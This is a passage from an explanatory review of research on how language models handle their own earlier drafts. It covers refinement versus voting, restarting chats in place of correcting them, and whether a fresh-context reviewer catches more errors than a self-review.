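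Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found a similar gap across 34 models and 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten points that a good answer must meet. When the models could revise their answers over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached 31.3%, and GPT-5 ended at 29.1%. When each turn listed the checklist points that the answer had missed, most large models passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. Their old drafts stayed in the context throughout. (The feedback is close to handing over the marking scheme, which few users could do.)

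Most feedback says more than "wrong" but less than a full marking scheme. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models flagged 877 solutions, of which 57.6% were right. After a retry with the suspect steps pointed out, 71.2% were right, and after a retry with detailed feedback, 76.2% were. Some of that gain would have come from any second attempt, but the extra five points with detailed feedback are due to the feedback.

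### Refining one answer or voting over several

Refining an answer and sampling new ones both use extra computation, so a fair comparison gives them the same amount. Huang, Chen and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind using debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On the grade-school maths problems, debate with nine responses from GPT-3.5 scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

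Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop in which each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next attempt. Averaged over 16 such chains, its accuracy fell from round to round. Majority voting over independent samples, by contrast, improved steadily as samples were added. Correct drafts do help, but in this loop the harm from wrong drafts outweighed that benefit.

Verma separated the effect of retrying from the effect of feedback. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder worked on 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries each. In one condition, the model received only the original task on each retry. In a second, it also received the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. In a third, it received the test output as well, and in a fourth, it had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the eighth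 retry.

| What the retry sees | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and "wrong" | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The same, with test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the two smaller models, asking again worked best and used the fewest output tokens. The differences at 7B are too small to mean much. Adding test output to the bare notice made no measurable difference, even though the output quoted failing cases from the same tests that decided the score. Compared with no retry at all, test output would have seemed to raise the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points, and this kind of comparison often makes such methods look successful. Verma also put two solved programs for other tasks into the prompt, and these made no difference, so the extra length was not the problem. *Feedback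 That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, where a recorded failure can make a small model more likely to repeat the failed step.

The same result holds in mathematics. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with voting over independent samples, using the same number of generated tokens, on models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. None was reliably better than voting in any of 36 comparisons. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, was still 3.6 and 6.3 points behind voting at 7B. Reflexion has the model retry only if it judges its answer wrong, but the 1.5B model judged every answer correct and so never retried.

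Mirzaei's cleanest test kept the samples fixed. The model drew eight answers, and either picked the best itself or let the most common one win. Counting beat picking by 5 to 17 points at 1.5B and 3B, and by an insignificant 1 to 2 points at 7B. (Voting does need enough samples. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) found that a vote over three lowered accuracy slightly on two tests.)

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that refinement can improve on voting alone. Its method draws eight answers, puts each separately through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then takes a vote. On 500 competition maths problems, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 29.4% with voting alone to 58.0%, and the method beat voting in most of the paper's other tests of four small models.

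The comparison, however, uses the same number of samples for both methods but not the same amount of computation. Refining each sample for four rounds, with three calls per round, brings the total to 104 model calls, against 8 for the vote. The baseline also looks weak. Mirzaei got 58.0% from the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen2.5 model by voting over eight samples on 150 problems of the same kind, with no refinement. The prompts and exact model version may differ, but the match suggests that the refinement rounds may have been making up for poor first answers. Refinement gained 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 79.0% with voting.

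### Stronger models

The harm from a failed draft shrinks as models improve. Verma pooled six configurations from two model families and found that a model's first-attempt success rate closely predicted how much it lost by seeing its failed program (a correlation of 0.96). The weakest, which solved 20% of the tasks at first, lost 13.8 points, and the strongest, which solved 71%, lost 1.9. Verma also found that larger models copied their earlier attempts about as much as smaller ones did. The copying hurts larger models less because their failed programs are closer to working. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule, but the trend fits GPT-5's modest losses in *Contextual Drag*.

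A newer result is more favourable to a second look. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second pass over 35 classifications of astronomical alerts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% accuracy both with and without extended reasoning, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones in either mode. The reported significance levels imply that it corrected 10 answers with reasoning and 15 without. GPT-5.4 corrected some answers, but its net gain could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same 29 classifications wrong on both passes.

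That test is small and compares the second pass with the first, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7 would have done as well in a fresh context. It does show that a frontier model can reread its own work without making it worse, unlike GPT-4 in the tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues.

### Cleaning up the draft, or training the model to drop it

If a label isn't enough, the system can change the draft itself. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways. In the first, a model revises the wrong draft, and a new call solves the problem with the revised draft in view. The second takes three calls. The model writes a plan from the problem alone, extracts from the draft only the correct steps that fit the plan, and solves the problem with that extract in view. The table gives scores for some of the pairings they tested. The prompts for the "wrong draft" column omit the instruction to check, as do those for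 the repaired versions.

| Model and task | Fresh context | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition maths (HMMT 2025) | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science questions (GPQA) | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B, competition maths (HMMT 2025) | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-32B, science questions (GPQA) | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
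| Qwen3-32B, reading code (CRUXEval) | 75.8 | 54.0 | 65.4 | 62.9 |

Across the six models and three tasks in their main comparison, filtering beat the untouched wrong draft all 18 times but beat a fresh context only 5 times. Revising was less reliable, probably because the revising model reads the wrong draft and is influenced by it in the same way. In filtering, the model avoids some of this influence by writing its plan before it sees the draft. Both methods at least double the compute needed for an answer. A fresh context uses less and usually does as well or better, so filtering makes most sense when the draft contains work that would take a lot of compute to redo.

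The other repair is to train the model further. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 constructed examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. In the examples with a wrong draft, the reasoning identifies the error and continues with a solution the model had written in a fresh context, with no reference to the draft. In the others, the reasoning confirms the draft and reuses its answer. They wanted the model to reset itself whenever it detected an error.

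With a wrong draft in view, the trained model's score rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. It gained 5.9 and 6.6 points on two other competitions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers produced smaller gains of 1.9 to 5.0 points.

Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. With a correct draft in view, the original model got 73.6% right on AIME 2025 and the trained one 49.0%. On the other three competitions, accuracy fell by 22 to 28 points. If training gains *G* points on wrong drafts and loses *L* on correct ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of wrong drafts exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). That threshold is 49% for AIME 2024, 93% for AIME 2025, and about 81% for the other two competitions. Even on AIME 2024, where the training worked best, the trained model got 40.6% right with a wrong draft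 in view, compared with 51.9% for the untrained model in a fresh context.

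## Should users start a new chat, and what do they lose?

A user who sees a chat going wrong can get rid of a bad draft by opening a new chat and asking again. Laban and colleagues recommend this to anyone who has the time, and they advise merging all the instructions into one message first. They also tested restating everything in the old chat, which would be less trouble.

### Restating the request in the old chat

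They tried two kinds of repetition on the code, database, software-command and maths tasks. In the first, the conversation runs as usual until the user sends a last message that restates every piece of the instruction and tells the model its earlier answers were wrong. In the second, each message repeats everything the user has said so far before adding the next piece. The table gives average scores out of 100.

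| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message | With a final recap | With repetition in every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repetition in every message recovered 31% and 18%. Laban and colleagues consider the recap unrealistic, because nobody in a real conversation knows which message will be the last. But a user can send a recap after reading a wrong answer. The recap also gives the model one more attempt, which may explain part of its advantage over repetition.

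Neither remedy closed the gap, probably because both leave the model's earlier replies in place. The recap contains the same list as the single message, so the main difference is what comes before it. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points lower when the list came at the end of a conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower. These differences are the best available estimate of how much a new chat improves on a careful restatement in the old one.

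A newer model shows a similar pattern. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user adds details, changes them, or switches to a related task before arriving at the final request. In one test on database queries, they restated at every turn exactly what the user currently wanted, which raised GPT-5.5's accuracy after two task switches from 65% to 75%. The model scored 80% when the same request came in a single message.

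Restating the user's messages did close the gap in some systems that look up documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested seven search methods and reports that restating could restore single-message performance in the three that have a model pick out the names or keywords in a question before searching. The other four recovered only part of the loss. In these systems, restating also improves the search query, which it can't do in an ordinary chat.

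Reminders address only some programming failures. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models each worked on 542 small programs over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs ended up passing fewer of the original tests than at the start, and later rounds rarely fixed what had broken. Four annotators sorted 384 failures by cause. They attributed 21.1% to losing track of an earlier requirement and 55.7% to new code that conflicted with existing behaviour, such as an input check that rejected inputs the program used to accept. Repeating the old requirements may help with these conflicts too, but the model still has to make the new code work with the old.

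Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeDT* that a new chat doesn't help while the user is still supplying details. Their method instead keeps the user's messages and labels each with a score for its relevance to the goal. It beat the ordinary conversation in all nine combinations of model and task. But the labels may not be the cause. In their worked example, the method labels both the question and a fact needed to answer it "uncertain". The annotated history also appears to contain only the user's messages, so some of the gain may come from leaving out the model's replies.

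### Merging five messages into one

The snowball problem from the sharded test shows how to write the new prompt. Its five messages hold the question, the rate, the target, the melting and a remark that the fight is with Jay's sister. To merge them, the user rereads their own messages, puts the question together with the facts it depends on, and leaves out the model's replies:

> Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but he loses 2 to melting every quarter of an hour. How many hours will he need to have 60?

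The new prompt leaves out the sister because she doesn't affect the answer. If the user had first set the target at 40 and later raised it to 60, it would include only the 60. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

A user can easily spoil this prompt by bringing an answer over from the old chat. The model may have answered "three hours" there before it learned about the melting, and a user who remembers that might write: "Jay needs 3 hours to make 60 snowballs, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it really take?" Both statements are true, but they suggest starting from three hours and adding a correction. In three hours 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, which gives 4.2. That answer ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time. Continuing the correction gives 3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …, which adds up to 5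 hours. A strong model would probably avoid this mistake. The single-message scores in the table don't measure this risk, because Laban and colleagues built the list from the original instruction, not from a user's memory of a failed conversation.

Laban and colleagues suggest asking the old chat to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into a new one. This saves typing, but the model writes the summary with its own mistakes still in its context.

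Tack and colleagues tested a skill close to the one this shortcut relies on. At the end of each turn in a set of maths conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details, 96% after they had changed details twice, and 82% after they had switched tasks twice. The shortcut therefore looks fairly safe in a chat about one task and less safe in one that has switched tasks. Either way, the user should delete anything in the summary that they never said.

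The new prompt should also be a single message. Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions and split each into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces. (These were long instructions, so a simple request may survive being split in two.)

Wording matters most when the chat searches documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, joining the pieces of a question into a list cut the share of relevant passages that a keyword search found from 45.6% to 18.6%, and answer scores fell by 11.7 points out of 100. Scores fell by only 1.4 to 2.8 points with the three methods that first pick out names or keywords. In such a chat, a user should rewrite the pieces as one natural question instead of pasting them as a list.

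### What developers advise

Anthropic gives the most specific advice in its guide to Claude Code, a programming agent that works on a user's files. If a user has corrected Claude more than twice on the same issue, Anthropic recommends clearing the session and writing a more specific prompt that includes what the user has learned. It claims that this "almost always outperforms" a long session full of corrections, but gives no figures. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of clearing the context, because the new session has a better prompt too.

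Anthropic's help pages recommend correcting a first mistake in the same chat by pointing out what is wrong, so that Claude keeps everything else. This is reasonable when most of the answer is good, since a new chat would discard the good part.

GitHub tells Copilot Chat users to stay in the same conversation while they debug one error over several prompts, whereas Anthropic advises clearing the session after two failed corrections. GitHub's reasons are that the earlier messages are still relevant and that good context management uses fewer paid credits. GitHub doesn't offer accuracy data either.

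OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* recommends starting a new chat when ChatGPT is slow or unresponsive and the conversation is long. This advice concerns speed, not the accuracy of the answers.

Anthropic and GitHub both recommend starting a new chat for a new task. Tack and colleagues provide some evidence on this advice, although they did not set out to test it. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 solved when the full request came in one message and when the same request came at the end of different kinds of conversation.

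| Task | One message | Two details added | Two details changed | Two switches of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Web research | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repairs | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks did the most harm in maths and database queries, but in web research adding details did far more harm than switching tasks. The software test had only 50 problems, so each is worth two points and the differences in that row mean little. The new task in these conversations shares some details with the old one, so a user who starts a new chat has to copy those details over.

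All of these measurements come from simulated users, who never forget what they said or get tired of typing. Laban and colleagues' only evidence about real people is an anecdote that users of Cursor, a programming tool, recommend in an online forum starting new conversations "whenever they can". The simulations can't show how many people follow this advice, or whether those who do get better results for the time they spend. Answering the second question would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to continue or restart and counted the time they spent writing the new prompt.

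### What a restart costs

The most obvious drawback of starting a new chat is retyping, which takes longer after a longer conversation. Users can merge five short messages in a minute, but forty messages about a report or a program may contain dozens of small decisions. They will probably remember the big ones and leave out remarks that seemed unimportant, such as a mention of cat hair on the couch that should have ruled out lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

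If the user settled something by writing "go with the second option", they have to copy the option itself from the model's reply into the new prompt. The same applies to a good paragraph or a working function. Copying only the useful part leaves the rest of the reply behind, but any mistake in the copied part carries over.

A partial restart can avoid much of this. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every prompt, and users can go back to one and restore the conversation, the files or both. This works well when the user knows where things went wrong, because it keeps everything before the mistake and removes everything after it. Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only the changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools, so going back won't undo changes Claude made to files by running commands. Many chat apps let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, which does the same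 for the conversation.

Users can also do the merging at the start. For larger programming jobs, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user, write a specification, and carry it out in a new session. The user's decisions are then saved in the specification if the session is restarted later. Because Claude writes the specification, the user still needs to check it for assumptions Claude has made.

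Users should save anything they need from the old chat before starting a new one. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, people who use ChatGPT without logging in cannot reopen a chat once they start another.

### When the new chat is not empty

Users lose less by starting a new chat when a memory feature carries their notes into it, but the feature can carry over mistakes too. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and users can keep commands, style rules and other lasting instructions there so they don't have to repeat them. Anthropic describes its clear command as a way to "start fresh but keep project memory".

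Users can also ask Claude to "remember" a rule during a session. Suppose Claude wrongly concludes that a test fails because of an outdated library, and the user tells it to remember that. Clearing the session removes the faulty reasoning, but the stored conclusion returns in the next session without the evidence that might have exposed it. The command for viewing memory shows which notes Claude is using, so it makes sense to check them before blaming the model for repeating an error. Anthropic also advises keeping the file short, because Claude starts to ignore rules when there are too many.

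The same can happen in any chat app that saves notes from past conversations. If an app had stored "the warehouse holds 120 crates" from the ledger example, a new chat would start from the wrong total. Users who want a clean second opinion should delete those notes, or turn memory off if the app allows it.

Old mistakes can also return through files. Clearing a Claude Code session empties the context but leaves the code on disk, so the new session may read the faulty program and build on it. To remove the mistake completely, the user has to restore the files as well.

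### How long the advice will stay useful

Newer models still do worse in long conversations, but the drop is smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the sharded test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the original study. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in a single one.

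The size of the drop now depends heavily on the model and on what the user does. GPT-5.5 lost three points on maths when the user only added two details, but 18.5 when the user also changed details and switched tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 16 points in the second case, but only two on software repairs. In the document-search tests, GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points when the question arrived in pieces. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7, although the difference between its good and bad runs nearly doubled.

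Training can remove much of what remains. *Found in Conversation* describes a two-stage method. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to ask for missing details instead of guessing, and to answer only when it has everything. In the second, one copy of the model reads the whole problem in a single message, while another reads it in pieces over a conversation that includes its own replies. Training then adjusts the second copy so that the probabilities it gives to each word of the final answer move closer to the first copy's. The first copy can act as the teacher because the model can already solve the problem when it reads everything at once.

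Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested their method on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On maths problems given in pieces, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage and to 71.7% after both, about the same as the 71.5% it originally scored with a single message. Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, which is 92% of its single-message score. The other three models reached a share of their single-message scores between Phi-4's and Llama's, or equal to Llama's. Four methods that left the models unchanged, such as instructing them to wait for all the information, helped little or made results worse.

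The method lowered the smallest model's score on single-message problems from 60.2% to 52.6%, while the others lost at most 4.4 points. The maths test used only about 100 problems, and all the models were much smaller than those behind the main chat products. The simulated users also cooperated in the main tests. In a small extra test, they gave false values and corrected them later, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as before. They never switched to another task, the change that lowered GPT-5.5's scores most in maths and database queries.

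## Does a reviewer that has not seen the conversation catch more errors?

Restarting a chat means redoing the work, so it often takes less work to keep the output and ask a fresh model call to check it. In the separate-session test of 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims when they could not see the original exchange, which suggested that a fresh check would help. Later tests support this only in part. Models do judge their own work less accurately within the conversation that produced it, but in one experiment that compared complete reviews, a fresh reviewer had only a small and uncertain advantage over a single ordinary self-review.

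### How an independent verifier works

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, describes a four-step procedure. The user and the model produce something in one session. The user copies out only the finished piece. A new session reviews it using a checking prompt. The user then takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, for correction. Song's prompt asks whether the facts are right, whether any parts contradict each other, whether the piece would work in its intended setting, whether readers could misunderstand it and whether anything important is missing. For each problem, the reviewer gives a location, a description, a severity and a suggested fix. The reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens (short units of text), while a typical working session has accumulated 50,000 or more, so this can cost less than asking for a review in the old conversation.

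Programmers can easily give their work to a fresh reviewer because it is already in files. Slides from UT Austin show how to do this with Claude Code. One command saves the changed lines of a program (the diff) to a file, and another starts a new call that reads only that file and a review prompt. Anthropic also recommends giving the reviewer the diff and the criteria without the reasoning behind the change. In mathematics, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent keeps its context while it works on a proof, so it can still refer to its failed attempts. A fresh referee sees only the proof and its references, and returns errors, gaps and hints for repair.

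The slides warn that a new context "is not automatically smarter", and the reviewer is often the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why the reviewer can still find errors. It can concentrate on testing particular claims, whereas the author had to produce a whole answer. It can look up a source or redo a calculation for one doubtful claim. If it receives several attempts at the same task, it can start with the points where they differ.

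A reviewer that sees only the exported work can still pick up the author's mistake from it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on code changes that contained bugs. In a task from Selenium, a browser automation tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described what it was supposed to do. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns, so they mostly relied on reading it. It therefore makes sense to leave out the author's description and have the reviewer run the work where possible. The reviewer also needs the original request to tell whether the program meets it.

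### Answering check questions without the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built an early form of fresh-context verification at Meta. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft's facts, answers them, and revises the draft using those answers. In their example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked only where she was born, it answers Chicago, and it drops her from the final list.

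Dhuliawala and colleagues varied what Llama 65B, a model without chat training, had in its context while it answered its own check questions. In one version, it wrote the questions and answers in a single pass with the draft in its context. In the others, new calls received only the questions, either all together or one per call. The table gives scores out of 100. The score for the two list tasks is precision, the share of listed names that are correct. The score for questions with several answers is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave. The score for biographies is the share of facts that an automatic checker confirmed.

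| What the model sees while checking | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
| Draft and questions | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| All questions, no draft | 36 | 21 | not reported | not reported |
| One question per call, no draft | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft during checking helped on all four tasks, but on every task except the Wikipedia lists, the model gained more from the checking itself. On the birthplace lists, checking with the draft in view added 12 points, and hiding the draft added another 3 to 7. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. On biographies, the largest gain, from 63.7 to 71.4, came from a separate call that compared the answer to each check with the draft and marked inconsistencies.

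About 17% of the names in Llama's birthplace lists were correct, but when it answered a question about each name separately, it was right about 70% of the time. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, with a precision of 22% compared with 19% on the Wikipedia lists when each call contained one question. In a few examples, ChatGPT also tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. An open question such as "When did the war end?" is therefore a better check than "Did the war end in 1848?"

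The method removes correct answers along with errors. On average, the number of wrong names in a birthplace list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. The model writes its check questions from the draft, so it can't easily notice what the draft left out.

### The same error in two places

Models respond differently to an error in their own words than to one in a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, the model's own reply already begins by saying that the answer is 3, and the model continues from there. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the user but leaves its own error alone. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction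 blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer on the easiest questions 90.6% of the time when the error was the user's and 46.2% when the error was its own. Its blind spot on these questions, the relative drop in accuracy, was 49% (1 − 0.462/0.906). The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, tested on three sets of questions from trivial ones to multi-step maths. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

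Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they recovered better from their own errors than from errors attributed to someone else. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The median example of ordinary chat data contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind, while the median example contains 30 in one collection of reasoning text and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning text cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so most of these models could already fix the error.

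The 64.5% figure doesn't measure the share of errors a fresh reviewer would recover, because Tsui planted the errors and the model had to interrupt itself mid-reply, whereas a user who asks for a review starts a new turn. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

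*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an ordinary review. Models wrote patches for real software bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose tests show whether a patch works, and then rated the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. A model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

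AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it. Most of the fall came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

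Placing patches from a different model in the rater's own turn did not lower the AUROC, which stayed at 0.99. Stating in the prompt who wrote a patch also made little difference. In a related test, where models rated how risky insecure patches were, such statements typically moved the average rating by no more than about half a point out of ten. So the bias seems to arise only when a patch is in the rater's own turn and the rater wrote it. Testing a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches it did not write would therefore miss the problem.

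Any earlier text may also make a model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took reasoning that models had nearly finished with long or multi-turn contexts, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the models complete it again with different amounts of text before it. It reports that even 128 tokens of extra text made the models stop reasoning more often and use fewer words associated with checking and doubt.

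Reviewing in a new context doesn't remove a model's bias towards its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to medical image questions in a new context, without knowing who had written them, and still favoured their own wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from their own model family.

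### Cross-Context Review and its correction

Song tested whether these differences matter for a complete review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors of different types, 150 in all. For example, a function for counting working days excluded Sundays but not Saturdays, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

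The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program gave each review an F1 score by matching its findings to the list of planted errors, using line numbers and shared keywords. The table shows Song's original and corrected averages.

| Review | What the reviewer reads | F1, first version | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-review | Whole conversation | 24.6 | 27.1 |
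| Second self-review | Whole conversation and the first review | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| New session with request | Original request and the piece | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| New session, piece only | The piece | 28.6 | 28.6 |

The first version of the paper reported that a new session that read only the piece had a statistically significant advantage over all three alternatives. Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that the model had produced these descriptions and excluded the run.

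The excluded run had pulled the self-review average down from 27.1 to 24.6, so it must have scored about 3 × 24.6 − 2 × 27.1 = 19.6. Without it, the fresh reviewer's advantage shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.5. Song had also based the original significance tests on the first run alone, the only run in which the fresh reviewer came first among the four conditions. A test on all the remaining runs gives a *p* value of 0.26 for the gap, so chance could easily explain it.

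After the correction, fresh reviewers still had an advantage over reviewers doing a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004, adjusted for multiple comparisons). Fresh reviewers reported 4.5 problems per piece, of which 1.4 matched planted errors, while same-session reviewers reported 5.5, of which 1.1 matched. Song now concludes that a second review should be done in a new session, and no longer claims that a fresh review beats a single self-review.

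Even the best condition missed most of the planted errors. A fresh reviewer found 40% of the critical errors, 29% of the major ones and 18% of the minor ones. It did much better on code, with an F1 of 40.7, than on tutorials (24.5) or scripts (20.7). Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that two fresh reviews in separate sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, compared with about 27% for one.

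Besides the conversation history, the comparison also changes whether the reviewer has read the original request. A self-reviewer has, while a fresh reviewer given only the piece has not. Song's fresh sessions with the request give a cleaner comparison. They scored 23.8, below the self-review's 27.1, but Song didn't test that difference. In the follow-up, Song had models from other companies review the same pieces with and without the request. Removing it raised the F1 of the two weaker models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered that of the strongest, GPT-5.4, by 0.2. Song didn't test these differences either, so it isn't clear whether a reviewer should see the request.

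The model also wrote its self-reviews in Korean, the language of the conversation, and its fresh reviews in English. It may reason better in English, but the matching program compared keywords with a Korean list and so may have missed some correct English findings. Song says the direction of the resulting error is uncertain.

The program also counts a real flaw that nobody planted as a false finding, so the precision figures may be too low. Every piece contained errors, so the experiment can't show how often a fresh reviewer would object to a sound one. Song has only transcribed results, not raw model output, for the other self-review records.

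Song's result seems to conflict with that of Khullar and colleagues, who found a large advantage for a fresh context. The planted errors may explain this. If models are lenient mainly toward their own mistakes, an experiment with planted errors would understate the benefit of a fresh reviewer. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since rating a whole patch is easier than locating five errors in a tutorial.

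Song also used the method on the paper itself. A new session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session found 10 more, all in the references, where 7 of 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. Song found the problem with the third run only by comparing the records with the raw files, which a reviewer who reads only the finished text can't do.

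### How an earlier review moves the threshold

A reviewer's context may also include its own earlier checks, since an automated pipeline can run several in the same conversation, with repairs in between. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested how one earlier exchange affects the next verdict. They used worked solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had marked every step as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm.

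In the main condition, the model had already audited a solution to a different problem and then answered a request to repair it. In the control condition, its context held an exchange of the same length unrelated to auditing. The text of the new task was identical in both conditions. Three open-weight models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B) judged 465 correct solutions, eight times each, under five wordings of the instruction.

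The earlier audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Without the earlier exchange, under the main wording, the Qwen models had flagged 18.5% and 23.2% of the correct solutions, and Ministral 69.1%. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by a further 4 to 6 points when its earlier audit covered a solution that really contained an error. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply repeats the tone of its last verdict, which is otherwise plausible because most of the Qwen models' earlier audits had ended with "correct". Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no single component of the exchange that explains the effect in all three models.

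A lower false-alarm rate can mean that the reviewer has become better at telling good work from bad, or merely that it has become more reluctant to object. Signal-detection theory separates the two. It needs the hit rate *H*, the share of faulty work that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound work that it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

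d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

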